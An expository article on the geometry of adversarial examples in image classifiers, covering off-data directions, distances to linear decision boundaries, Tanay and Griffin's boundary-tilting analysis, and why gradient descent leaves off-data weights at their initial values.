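# Adversarial perturbations orthogonal to the data: theory for linear networks and its extension to nonlinear models

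## Data subspaces, perturbations and distance to the decision boundary

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a trained classifier give a different answer. For example, changing a few pixel values by amounts no viewer would notice can make an image classifier answer "truck" for an image it had correctly classified as "cat". Researchers reported the effect in neural networks in 2013 and still disagree about its causes.

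One explanation for adversarial examples is that training data usually fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. A grid of random pixel values, for instance, almost never looks like a photograph. In directions where the training examples do not vary at all, they provide no evidence about the right answer, and accuracy on ordinary test examples does not measure how the classifier behaves there. For linear classifiers, a short calculation gives the exact size of the smallest change in those directions that flips the answer.

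### Linear classifiers and the size of a change

An input of d numbers is a vector x in d-dimensional space, and d is its ambient dimension. Papers in this field often use two image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels, so d = 784. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of ten kinds of object at 32 × 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3072.

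A classifier assigns a label to every x. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a linear classifier computes

f(x) = w·x + b

and answers with the sign of the result. Training adjusts the weight vector w and the number b until the signs fit a set of labelled examples. The decision boundary is the set of points where f(x) = 0: a line in the plane, a flat sheet in three dimensions, a hyperplane in general. The vector w stands perpendicular to it.

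A small perturbation δ is adversarial at x if f(x + δ) and f(x) have different signs. Two norms are commonly used to measure the size of δ. The L2 norm, written ‖δ‖, is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. Changing every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.01 gives an L∞ norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of 0.28, because the image has 784 pixels and √784 × 0.01 = 0.28.

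### The data subspace and its complement

In a simple two-dimensional example, all the training points lie on the horizontal axis, with negatives to the left of the origin and positives to the right. The horizontal axis is the data subspace P, the smallest linear subspace that contains every training input. The vertical axis is P⊥, the set of all directions orthogonal to P. These are called off-data directions, and the data have zero variance along them. (If the points lie on a line that misses the origin, subtracting their mean shifts the line so that it passes through the origin.) The codimension ℓ is the number of dimensions in P⊥, here 1.

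Every vector splits in exactly one way into a part in P and a part in P⊥. The projection onto P⊥, written Π, keeps only the part in P⊥. If P is the horizontal axis, for example, Π sends the point (3, 2) to (0, 2). Every training input x lies in P, so Πx = 0. The off-data weights are Πw, the part of the weight vector w in P⊥, which need not be zero. They are orthogonal to any x in P and so contribute nothing to w·x. Two classifiers that differ only in Πw therefore give identical outputs on every example in P.

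### Two distances to the boundary

Adding δ to x changes the output by w·δ, so reaching the boundary requires w·δ = −f(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖. Therefore ‖δ‖ must be at least

|f(x)| / ‖w‖,

and the perturbation δ = −f(x)w/‖w‖², which runs straight along w, achieves this. (By convention, landing on the boundary counts as changing the label.) Geometrically the move drops a perpendicular from x to the boundary. *DeepFool* (2015) turns the same formula into an attack on nonlinear classifiers by replacing the classifier with a linear approximation, taking the step, and repeating until the sign changes.

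Now allow only moves in P⊥. For such a δ the part of w inside P drops out, so w·δ = (Πw)·δ. The same inequality then gives

|f(x)| / ‖Πw‖,

with δ = −f(x)Πw/‖Πw‖² as the smallest perturbation. If Πw = 0, no off-data move of any size changes the answer. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, give this closed form for an arbitrary subspace and for more than two classes, where the difference between two class scores takes the place of f and the difference between their weight vectors takes the place of w.

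Some numbers in the plane help. Let the data be (−1, 0) and (1, 0), with b = 0. The weights (1, 0) and (1, 5) both produce outputs of −1 and +1 on these points. With (1, 0) the boundary is at distance 1, and vertical moves never reach it. With (1, 5) it is at distance 1/√26, about 0.196, and a vertical move of 0.2 suffices. Nearly all of the second classifier's fragility is off-data. In general the squared length of w is the sum of the squared lengths of its two parts, so

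1/(full distance)² = 1/(distance within P)² + 1/(off-data distance)².

The shorter of the two restricted distances dominates. A comfortable margin along the data offers no protection if the off-data distance is short.

The best off-data move lies along Πw for every input, and only its sign and length depend on x. A linear classifier with non-zero off-data weights therefore has a universal perturbation, a single direction that changes the prediction for many inputs.

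For the L∞ norm, the unrestricted distance is |f(x)| divided by ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights, and the best perturbation moves every coordinate with a non-zero weight by the same amount. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives the general rule for all such norms. Replacing w with Πw gives |f(x)|/‖Πw‖₁, which is in general only a lower bound on the off-data distance, because the equal-sized move need not lie in P⊥. The bound is exact when P⊥ is spanned by coordinate axes, such as those of pixels that are always black.

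Fawzi and colleagues proved that, for a linear classifier, the L2 distance to the decision boundary within a random subspace of dimension m is, with high probability, about √(d/m) times the full distance. Along a single random direction, the distance is larger by a factor of about √d, which is why classifiers tolerate random noise so much better than adversarial perturbations. In a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions, it is larger by a factor of only 10, so even a modest codimension would give an attacker enough directions to find relatively small perturbations. This estimate does not carry over directly to P⊥, which is not random relative to a trained w because training fits w to data that lie in P. Trained weights can keep a random off-data part from before training, but finding its size relative to the rest of w requires an analysis of training.

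### Why an off-data change of label is an error

Some changes of label are correct. If someone paints over a 5 until it becomes a 3, the classifier ought to change its answer. An off-data move is different, and Pythagoras shows why. For any x and any example x′ in P, and any δ in P⊥,

‖x + δ − x′‖² = ‖x − x′‖² + ‖δ‖².

A perturbation orthogonal to the data subspace increases the input's squared distance from every example of both classes by the same amount, so the order of its neighbours does not change. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, use this to argue that a label change caused by such a perturbation is unwanted, whatever the perturbation's size. Painting the missing strokes of a 3 over a 5 could not be such a perturbation, because it brings the image nearer to the 3s.

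Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, distinguish two decision boundaries. The first is the one a human judge would draw through the whole input space. The second is the one the model learns, which follows the human boundary where there are data and extrapolates elsewhere. They illustrate this with data on short line segments in a plane, where the two boundaries agree on the segments and diverge between them. In their MNIST example, people still read a 5 after slight changes to its background pixels, but the network classifies it as a 3.

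The argument rests on the assumption that future inputs also lie in P. Since n training examples span at most n dimensions, off-data directions always exist when there are fewer examples than coordinates. Some of these directions may be off-data only because the sample is small. If new examples vary along them, sensitivity there is less clearly a mistake.

### Real images have low variance, seldom zero variance

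Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to check how many directions a data set leaves unused. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of most remaining variance orthogonal to that one, and so on until it has d directions. If the data lay exactly in a lower-dimensional subspace, the variances would all be zero after some point.

For real images, the variances of the trailing components mostly get small without reaching zero. Melamed and colleagues found that 95% of the variance lies in 153 of 784 components for MNIST and in 216 of 3072 for CIFAR-10, while 90% lies in 86 and 98 components, respectively. They offer these counts as evidence that the low-dimensional assumption arises in practice, and the images are close to a much lower-dimensional subspace. But the last 5% of the variance is spread over 631 directions in MNIST and 2856 in CIFAR-10,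 and these are low-variance directions rather than off-data ones. The last 74 components of MNIST come close to being off-data. They have practically zero variance, as Carlini and Wagner (2017) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, because pixels at the border are nearly always black.

The difference matters because components with little variance can contain a lot of information. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) removed the first 512 principal components from CIFAR-10, which left about 2% of the variance. An ordinary convolutional network trained on what remained reached about 85% test accuracy. A network trained on only the last 1024 components, which hold 0.02% of the variance, still reached 39%, compared with 10% for guessing. A network trained on only the first 16 components, which hold about 72% of the variance, reached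 just 43%.

So a classifier that responds to low-variance directions may be using real evidence about the label. The distance formula still holds for these directions, since it works for any subspace. But the rest of the off-data argument fails, because the weights along a low-variance direction affect the outputs on training examples, and a small move along it can bring an input closer to the other class.

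### Why intrinsic dimension gives much smaller numbers

Papers on this subject often report a far lower figure, the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to describe the data near any one point. Most estimators use how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a surface, and multiplies it by 2^k in k dimensions. An estimator can therefore calculate the dimension from the ratios between distances to nearer and farther neighbours. Local PCA instead runs PCA on small patches of the data and counts the components needed to explain most of the variance.

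| Measure | Source | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient dimension | | 784 | 3072 |
| Components for 95% of variance | Melamed and colleagues | 153 | 216 |
| Local PCA | Haldar and colleagues | 38 | 9 |
| Neighbour distances, maximum likelihood | Haldar and colleagues | 13.36 | 27.66 |
| Ratio of two nearest neighbours | Haldar and colleagues | 14.90 | 31.65 |

These estimates are rough. Local PCA gives MNIST a higher dimension than CIFAR-10, while the neighbour methods give it a lower one. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) got values from 7 to 13 for MNIST and from 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 by changing how many neighbours the estimator uses. For the single digit 1, Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, report values from about 8 to 85 across methods.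 *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, from an approach based on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

Part of the spread in intrinsic dimension estimates has known causes. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) explain in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* that estimates from distances tend to be too low and estimates from angles too high. Noise also raises estimates.

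Even a perfect estimator of intrinsic dimension would disagree with PCA, because the two measure different things. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) gives the example of a spiral that winds through all ten dimensions of a ten-dimensional space. Its intrinsic dimension is 1, because the distance travelled along the curve is enough to locate any point on it. Yet no smaller linear subspace contains the spiral, so there is no off-data direction, even though the ambient dimension exceeds the intrinsic dimension by nine.

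The linear formulas use the dimension of P, so we cannot subtract 30 from 3072 and conclude that CIFAR-10 has about 3040 off-data directions. When data are curved, the perpendicular directions change from point to point and require a separate theory.

### Directions that do not affect the output

P⊥ depends only on the data, whereas the input directions that have no effect on a trained model's output depend only on its weights. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix A, adding any δ with Aδ = 0 to that input changes neither the product nor anything computed from it. These δ form the null space of A. *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls them harmless perturbations and notes that they span n − rank(A) dimensions for an n-dimensional input.

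Perturbations in a linear layer's null space are harmless at any size because they leave the layer's output unchanged. On a CIFAR-10 network, Chen and colleagues increased the size of harmless perturbations 32-fold and the output error stayed below 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. Gaussian noise over the same range raised the error from 0.12 to 5.0. Harmless perturbations could also make images hard for people to recognise without any loss of network accuracy. A layer with at least as many outputs as inputs usually has no null space, so even its least harmful direction has a weak effect on the output. Nonlinear layers can add harmless perturbations that depend on the input. For example, a ReLU unit, which replaces negative values with zero, keeps giving zero as long as its input stays negative.

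These directions are not the same as off-data ones, and a direction can belong to just one of the two sets. In the plane example with weights (1, 5), the vertical direction is off-data and very effective, while (5, −1) is harmless although it runs mostly along the data. The sets overlap heavily in high dimensions. A linear classifier's output is constant along every direction perpendicular to w, so within a P⊥ of dimension ℓ, at least ℓ − 1 dimensions are harmless and only movement along Πw can change the output. A random off-data move typically changes the output by only about 1/√ℓ as much as a move of the same length along Πw. Tests with random off-data noise could therefore make a classifier seem insensitive to off-data changes even when a much smaller perturbation along Πw would flip its answer.

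## How a linear boundary can tilt towards the data without losing accuracy

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known explanation of adversarial examples, which is that a linear model becomes vulnerable simply by having enough inputs. This explanation does not involve unused directions.

### The argument from dimension

Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to add ε where the weight is positive and subtract it where the weight is negative. If the d weights have average size m, this changes the output by εmd. For fixed ε and m, this change grows with d, so many invisible changes to pixels add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to "accidental steganography", the hiding of a message inside a picture, because the model responds to any signal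 that lines up with its weights, however faint.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports a test of logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, trained to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images, but 99% after every pixel was changed by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the output w·x, like the perturbation's effect, is a sum over d pixels. If weights and pixels keep their typical values as the image grows, both sums grow in proportion to d and their ratio stays constant. To check this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation, added a little noise to both versions, and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on each. An SVM looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the two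 classes. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Perturbations needed an L2 norm of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones to make the SVMs misclassify 99% of the test digits. If the perturbations are spread evenly over the pixels, both norms amount to about 0.16 per pixel, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

Tanay and Griffin also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. An SVM trained on 5000 images per class gave the left half weights near zero and the right half roughly equal weights. An attacker who follows these weights turns a black right half grey and then white, and the image then actually belongs to the other class. The model is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and high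 dimension are not sufficient to produce adversarial examples.

### What later work found about dimension

The disagreement is about how the weights are arranged. The output grows in proportion to d only if the weights line up with the image, so that the contributions of neighbouring pixels add up. Random weights don't line up this way, so their contributions mostly cancel.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) calculates how vulnerability grows with the number of inputs, d, when the weights are random. Networks usually start training from random weights with variance proportional to 1/d, which keeps the typical output size independent of d. A typical weight then has size 1/√d, so the worst-case change in the output is about ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d. Vulnerability therefore grows as √d rather than d.

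For deep networks they used a first-order approximation, in which a small perturbation with L∞ norm ε can raise the loss (the error measure that training minimises) by up to about ε times the L1 norm of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. They proved that at the start of training this gradient norm grows as √d, where d is the input dimension, in almost any standard feedforward network with ReLU units. The proof does not cover trained weights, so they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a convolutional network at each size. Accuracy did not depend on the image size, but the gradient norm still grew as √d. Adversarial training (training on perturbed examples) weakened this growth and at high strength removed it.

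Copying pixels adds only off-data directions. When each pixel becomes a block of identical pixels, any change that raises some pixels in a block and lowers others by the same total is orthogonal to all the data. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) enlarged MNIST digits this way and found that ordinary training then gave classifiers that were much easier to fool. But they also proved that the best achievable robustness does not get worse. When each pixel becomes a b × b block, the L2 perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier grows by a factor of b, as does the L2 norm of the image. One half of the proof uses a classifier that averages each block, which cancels every off-data change, and then applies the best small-image classifier. Shafahi and colleagues therefore attributed the extra vulnerability to the training process.

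Dimension could also matter through geometry alone. Shafahi and colleagues proved that if each class is spread widely enough over the space of possible images, most of its members lie close to the boundary of any classifier. Real images do not seem to meet that condition. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) estimated the volume that image classes occupy and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as resolution rises.

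Higher resolution still made networks easier to fool in experiments by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. They shrank high-resolution photographs and generated images to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels per side, and trained 192 networks. For the most robust network at each size, the mean squared change per pixel needed for a 90% attack success rate fell from the smallest size to the largest by a factor of about 6 on food photographs and more than 20 on AI-generated images. The √d rule would give a factor of 39. For undefended networks on these two datasets, the factor ranged from about 6 to about 130, so the rule is a rough guide at best. Larger versions of real photographs also contain more detail, unlike images enlarged by copying pixels, and the researchers leave open whether the data or the architecture causes the trend.

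### Mirror images

Dimension alone does not determine whether a linear classifier is vulnerable, so Tanay and Griffin looked at the position of the boundary. They first defined adversarial examples without using a threshold for what counts as a "small" perturbation.

The nearest point on the boundary is a poor candidate, because the classifier has no confidence in either label there. Going the same distance again gives the mirror image of x,

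m(x) = x − 2f(x)w/‖w‖².

The mirror image of an input x across the boundary has output −f(x), so the classifier gives it the opposite label with the same confidence. If a boundary between 3s and 7s captures the real difference between the classes, the mirror image of a 3 should be a 7. Tanay and Griffin therefore count a classifier as free of adversarial examples only if reflection turns each class exactly into the other. The half-black, half-white images meet this condition, but handwritten digits do not.

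If reflecting across the boundary swaps the two classes, it must also swap their means, i and j. The only boundary that does this is the perpendicular bisector of the segment from i to j. This is the boundary of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class whose mean is closer. Tanay and Griffin use this classifier as the baseline, even where it has adversarial examples of its own.

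They then define the strength of the adversarial examples affecting the class with mean i as

s = arctan(‖j − m(i)‖ / ‖i − m(i)‖).

The denominator is the distance between the mean i and its reflection, and the numerator is the distance between that reflection and the other mean, j. The strength is zero if the reflection lands exactly on j. It approaches a right angle as the boundary approaches i, because a tiny move then changes the label.

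### Why the strength equals an angle

Suppose the boundary passes through the midpoint between the means i and j, and let a be the distance from the midpoint to either mean. The deviation angle δ is the angle between w and the line from i to j. The distance from i to the boundary is a cos δ, so reflecting i across the boundary moves it by 2a cos δ.

The midpoint lies on the boundary, so reflection preserves distances to it, and m(i) is also at distance a from the midpoint. This puts m(i) on the circle whose diameter is the line from i to j. The triangle with corners i, j and m(i) therefore has a right angle at m(i), which gives ‖j − m(i)‖ = 2a sin δ. The ratio in the definition is then tan δ, so s = δ.

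A boundary that misses the midpoint is closer to one class than the other. Measure positions from the midpoint, scale w to length 1, and let r be the bias divided by a. As long as the boundary still separates the means, the same calculation gives

s = arctan(√(sin²δ + r²) / (cos δ − r))

for the class on the negative side, and the same expression with cos δ + r for the class on the positive side. (The main text of the 2016 paper has these two signs the wrong way round, but the distances in its appendix lead to the version here.) A positive bias pushes the boundary towards the negative class and makes that class easier to attack.

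The average over both classes is simpler. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, showed that with equally many examples per class, the average distance from the training data to the boundary is

½‖j − i‖ cos δ,

with misclassified examples counted as negative. The bias cancels out. At a deviation angle of 60° the data are on average half as far from the boundary as they are under the nearest-centroid classifier, and at 83° they are an eighth as far.

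### Tilting along a direction of zero variance

A linear classifier can have a large deviation angle without losing accuracy. Let z be an off-data direction of length 1, and replace w with w + kz for some number k. This changes only the off-data weights, so every output on the data stays the same. But as k grows, the weight vector gets longer and the distance from x to the boundary, |f(x)|/‖w + kz‖, shrinks towards zero. Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) did this in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* with a logistic regression model for MNIST 3s and 7s. They used the last principal component as z and raised k from 0 to 100. The test error stayed at 2.0%, while the perturbation along z needed to make the model classify a 3 as a 7 became smaller and smaller.

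Tanay and Griffin's original derivation rotates the unit weight vector towards z, writing it as cos θ times a unit vector u orthogonal to z, plus sin θ times z. Since the data do not vary along z, increasing θ multiplies every signed distance to the boundary by the same positive factor, provided the bias scales with cos θ. Every point therefore stays on the same side of the boundary but moves closer to it.

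The deviation angle must then grow too. The line joining the class means lies in P, because the means are averages of points in P, so z is orthogonal to it. If φ is the angle between u and that line,

cos δ = cos θ cos φ.

As θ approaches a right angle, so does δ, whatever the value of φ. Therefore, for any linear classifier on data with an off-data direction, there is another linear classifier that gives the same answers on all the data but has arbitrarily strong adversarial examples.

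### Tilting along a direction of low variance

If the data vary slightly along z, tilting does change some labels. Tanay and Griffin calculated how many for data with a Gaussian distribution centred on the boundary, with variance v along z and variance V along u. Tilting from θ₁ to θ₂ changes the label of a share

(1/π) [arctan(√(v/V) tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v/V) tan θ₁)]

of the points. To see why, rescale the two axes so that the cloud of points becomes round. In a round cloud, the share of points that change sides when a line through the centre turns is the angle it turns through divided by π. Rescaling converts an angle θ into one whose tangent is √(v/V) tan θ, which is tiny unless θ is very close to a right angle.

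In the example, the variance ratio is 10⁻⁶, so its square root is 0.001, and the boundary tilts from 10% to 90% of a right angle, or from 9° to 81°. The tangents of these angles are 0.158 and 6.31. Multiplying them by 0.001 and taking arctangents gives 0.00016 and 0.00631 radians, and the difference divided by π is 0.00196. The tilt therefore changes about 0.2% of the labels, so accuracy can fall by at most about 0.2 percentage points, while the boundary ends up about six times closer to a typical point.

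A large enough tilt along a low-variance direction does lower accuracy, though. The same formula gives 1.8% of labels changed at 89° and 17% at 89.9°. Along an off-data direction, no labels change at any angle below 90°.

### Three types of adversarial example

The nearest-centroid classifier rarely has the lowest possible error, so some deviation from it is useful. Tanay and Griffin therefore plotted linear classifiers by error rate and deviation angle, and called the classifier with the smallest angle at each error rate optimal. The optimal classifiers form a curve from the nearest-centroid classifier, at angle zero, to the label boundary, their name for the classifier with the lowest error. They used these two classifiers to sort adversarial examples into three types.

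- Type 0 affects the nearest-centroid classifier itself.
- Type 1 affects classifiers whose deviation angle is no larger than that of the label boundary. A larger angle in this range can be the price of better accuracy.
- Type 2 affects classifiers with a larger angle than the label boundary. Some other linear classifier is then at least as accurate and less vulnerable.

Tilting the label boundary along an off-data direction, in which the data have zero variance, produces type 2 adversarial examples without changing the error. The definition of type 2 also allows directions with some variance, and the type 2 examples in Tanay and Griffin's experiments came from low-variance directions.

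### What trained support vector machines do

An SVM has a setting C, the penalty for training examples that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. A low C means strong regularisation, which keeps the weights small and allows some errors. A high C makes the SVM fit as many training examples as possible.

Tanay and Griffin trained SVMs on MNIST 3s and 7s with seven values of C, from 10⁻⁵ to 10. The deviation angle rose almost linearly with the logarithm of C, from 0.048 of a right angle (about 4°) to 0.92 (about 83°). Test error was lowest at C = 0.01. From C = 0.1 upwards, training error approached zero and test error rose, the usual sign of overfitting. As C increased, mirror images also moved closer to the originals, and the perturbations went from looking like the average 3 minus the average 7 to looking like random noise.

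The 2018 follow-up explains the trend through the length of w. An SVM's loss on an example is zero if the output has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1, and otherwise grows linearly with the shortfall. When ‖w‖ is small, all outputs are below 1 in magnitude, so every example contributes to the loss. Minimising the loss then means maximising the average distance to the boundary, ½‖j − i‖ cos δ, which is largest when the angle δ is zero. When ‖w‖ is large, almost all the loss comes from misclassified examples, so the boundary turns to fit those few and the average distance no longer matters. Tanay and Griffin repeated the experiment for every pair of MNIST digits. How far the boundary tilted depended on how hard the pair was to separate, so the tilt for 7s and 9s differed from the tilt for 0s and 1s.

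A small fraction of unlearnable images can be enough to tilt the boundary. In the problem with half-black and half-white images, Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images with noise, which no classifier can label better than by guessing. With regularisation, the SVM ignored most of the noise images and its boundary deviated by 0.032 of a right angle. Without regularisation, it fitted all of them and deviated by 0.97. Barely visible, noise-like perturbations then fooled the unregularised SVM, which had no adversarial examples before the noise images were added.

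Preprocessing can also tilt the boundary towards the data, even when the experimenter chooses C for the best accuracy. Pixelwise normalisation rescales each pixel to the same variance, and PCA whitening does this for each principal component. SVMs trained on 3s and 7s after these steps reached test errors of 1.2% and 1.5%, slightly better than without preprocessing, but their deviation angles in the original pixel space were 0.95 and 1.00 of a right angle. The boundaries tilt because regularisation limits the weights in the rescaled coordinates. If a component has standard deviation 0.001, whitening multiplies it by 1000, so a modest weight on the whitened component is equivalent to a weight 1000 times larger on the original one.

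After whitening, an invisible perturbation of size around 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to reach the mirror image. Rounding errors had given a tiny variance to components that should have had zero variance, and whitening magnified it until those components dominated the weight vector. The classifier performed very well on clean digits, but random noise would also fool it.

### Why the boundary never tilted along flat directions

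Tanay and Griffin also checked which directions the SVMs without preprocessing had tilted along. They took the part of each weight vector orthogonal to the line between the class means and divided it among 27 groups of 29 principal components, in order of decreasing variance. For C between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², high-variance groups dominated. At C = 0.01, where test error was lowest, the weight in each group was roughly proportional to the standard deviation of the data there. For higher C, the weight shifted to low-variance groups, but the last five groups, 145 directions in which the 3s and 7s do not vary, received no weight at any C.

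Tanay and Griffin's explanation is that a model can overfit along a direction only if the data varies in that direction. An SVM cannot fix a misclassified example by using a direction in which that example is no different from the others.

This accounts for the absence of any reason to use off-data weights, and the penalty on ‖w‖ supplies a reason not to. Split w into its part in the data subspace, w_P, and its off-data part, Πw. Regularised training minimises

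(loss on the training examples) + λ(‖w_P‖² + ‖Πw‖²),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The loss depends on w only through the outputs on the training examples. Deleting Πw leaves all these outputs unchanged and makes the penalty smaller. A weight vector with any off-data part therefore cannot be the minimum. The same reasoning applies to the max-margin solution, the classifier of smallest weight norm that gives every training point an output of at least 1 with the correct sign. In both cases w lies in the span of the data, which means that it is a weighted sum of training inputs. (If the data lie in a flat sheet that misses the origin, an unpenalised bias can absorb the constant that deleting the extra weight removes.)

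The argument does not rule out large weights on low-variance directions. Suppose that a misclassified example differs from the rest by an amount s along z. Shifting its output by 1 through z alone takes a weight of 1/s, which grows as s shrinks and adds λ/s² to the penalty. If λ is small enough, the reduction in loss outweighs the penalty. At s = 0, no weight along z affects the example's output, so the best weight is zero. An SVM can therefore put a very large weight on a direction with tiny variance but must put none on a direction with exactly zero variance, which is why rounding error alone made such a difference after whitening.

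The origin of off-data weights also helps to explain the conflicting results on dimension. Tanay and Griffin trained a regularised SVM on digits enlarged by interpolation, which creates off-data directions. The SVM gives these directions no weight, and gives them little weight when weak noise makes the data vary slightly along them. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks from random initial weights, which have components in all directions, including off-data ones. In a linear model, large off-data weights cannot come from the minimum-norm solution. Tanay, Andrews and Griffin added them by hand, but they can also remain from initialisation if training fails to remove them.

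### The hypothesis about deep networks

Tanay and Griffin noticed that the type 2 examples of their linear classifiers resembled those that Goodfellow and colleagues had found for GoogLeNet, a deep image classifier. In both cases the perturbation was barely visible, consisted mostly of fine detail, and had no obvious meaning. Tanay and Griffin suggested that adversarial examples in deep networks are also of type 2, and that overfitting causes them through a nonlinear form of boundary tilting.

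If so, suitable regularisation might remove them, but Tanay and Griffin did not know what kind would work. An L2 penalty had controlled the angle only when it applied directly to pixel weights, and deep networks compute their answers from features that may depend on the pixels in complicated ways. They also considered the possibility that networks with more parameters than training images cannot be regularised well enough.

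The 2016 paper contains no experiment on a deep network, so its only support for the hypothesis was a resemblance. This resemblance is weak evidence for overfitting in particular. Fine detail accounts for little of the variance in natural images, so any classifier that relies on low-variance directions would have noise-like adversarial perturbations. Such a classifier may be using real information about the label, as Prach and Lampert's results on CIFAR-10 show.

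## Why gradient descent leaves off-data weights at their starting values

Off-data weights left over from a random start survive training because gradient descent changes only the part of w inside the data subspace P.

To see why, write the average training loss as

J(w) = (1/n) Σ Jᵢ(w·xᵢ + b),

where Jᵢ measures the error on example i as a function of the model's output. Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from w. By the chain rule, the gradient is

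∇J(w) = (1/n) Σ gᵢxᵢ,

where gᵢ is a single number, the slope of Jᵢ at the current output. The gradient is therefore a weighted sum of training inputs. Every input lies in P, so the sum does too, and Π∇J(w) = 0. After any number of steps t,

Πw(t) = Πw(0).

This holds for any differentiable loss, any labels and any step size. It also holds for stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few randomly chosen examples at each step, and for momentum, which adds up past gradients, because both only add vectors in P.

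Advani (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, calls these directions a "frozen subspace". When there are fewer training examples than inputs, new examples can vary along some of the frozen directions, and the frozen weights add random errors to the outputs, which can harm ordinary test accuracy as well as robustness. *Minnorm training* (2018) reports that the test error of such linear networks grows with the size of the initial weights. The Minnorm algorithm, which shrinks the frozen weights to zero, removed this dependence, and its test error eventually matched that of a model whose frozen weights the researchers had deleted by hand.

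He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, showed the same insensitivity to off-data weights on MNIST. They trained a network with a fully connected first layer to 98.14% test accuracy, then added weights to that layer along the direction in which the images vary least. The network's output for an image of a 2 stayed the same, however large the added weights were. It changed only when the image was also moved along that direction.

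### How close the boundary comes

The initial scale β is the standard deviation of the random starting weights. With ℓ off-data directions, the squared length of Πw is a sum of ℓ random squares that average β², so

‖Πw‖ ≈ β√ℓ.

With 1000 input coordinates, a 100-dimensional data subspace and the common choice β² = 1/1000, the off-data weights have length √0.9, or about 0.95. Because there are 900 off-data directions, this length varies by only about 2% between random starts. An off-data move of length 3/0.95, or about 3.2, can cancel an output of 3. If the input's coordinates have a typical size of 1, the input has length √1000, or about 32, so the move is about a tenth as long as the input.

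With β² = 1/d, the off-data distance is |f(x)|√(d/ℓ). If 90% of the directions are still off-data and the output is still 3, a model with a million input dimensions also has an off-data distance of 3.2, but the input's length is now 1000. Relative to the input, the perturbation shrinks as 1/√d, the same scaling that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found for random weights.

Whether 3.2 is short compared with the distance along the data depends on w_P, the part of w that training does change. For an output of 3, the distances are:

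| Length of w_P | Distance within P | Off-data distance | Full distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.95 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 0.95 |

In the last row, deleting the off-data weights would lengthen the full distance by only 5%. The minimum length of w_P depends on how far apart the classes are. Suppose two training examples at distance D from each other have outputs of 3 and −3. The output must change by 6 over that distance, so w_P must be at least 6/D long, and the boundary is at most D/2 away from either example along the data. So if D is less than about 6.3, the boundary is closer along the data than off it. Frozen weights are the main weakness only when the classes are well separated within P.

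### What longer training does

With labels of +1 and −1, the logistic loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−q)), where q is the output multiplied by the label. Once the example is well classified, the slope of the loss shrinks roughly as e^(−q), so each step raises q by about c·e^(−q) for some constant c. Then e^q grows by about c per step, and q grows like the logarithm of the number of steps.

Raising the output from 3 to 30 therefore takes about e²⁷, or 5 × 10¹¹, times as many steps. If the model reached 3 after a thousand steps, reaching 30 would take about 17 years at a million steps per second. Melamed and colleagues rely on this slowdown when they treat training as effectively over once outputs reach modest values. If the number of steps is at most a power of d, the smallest correct output on the training set stays below roughly log²d.

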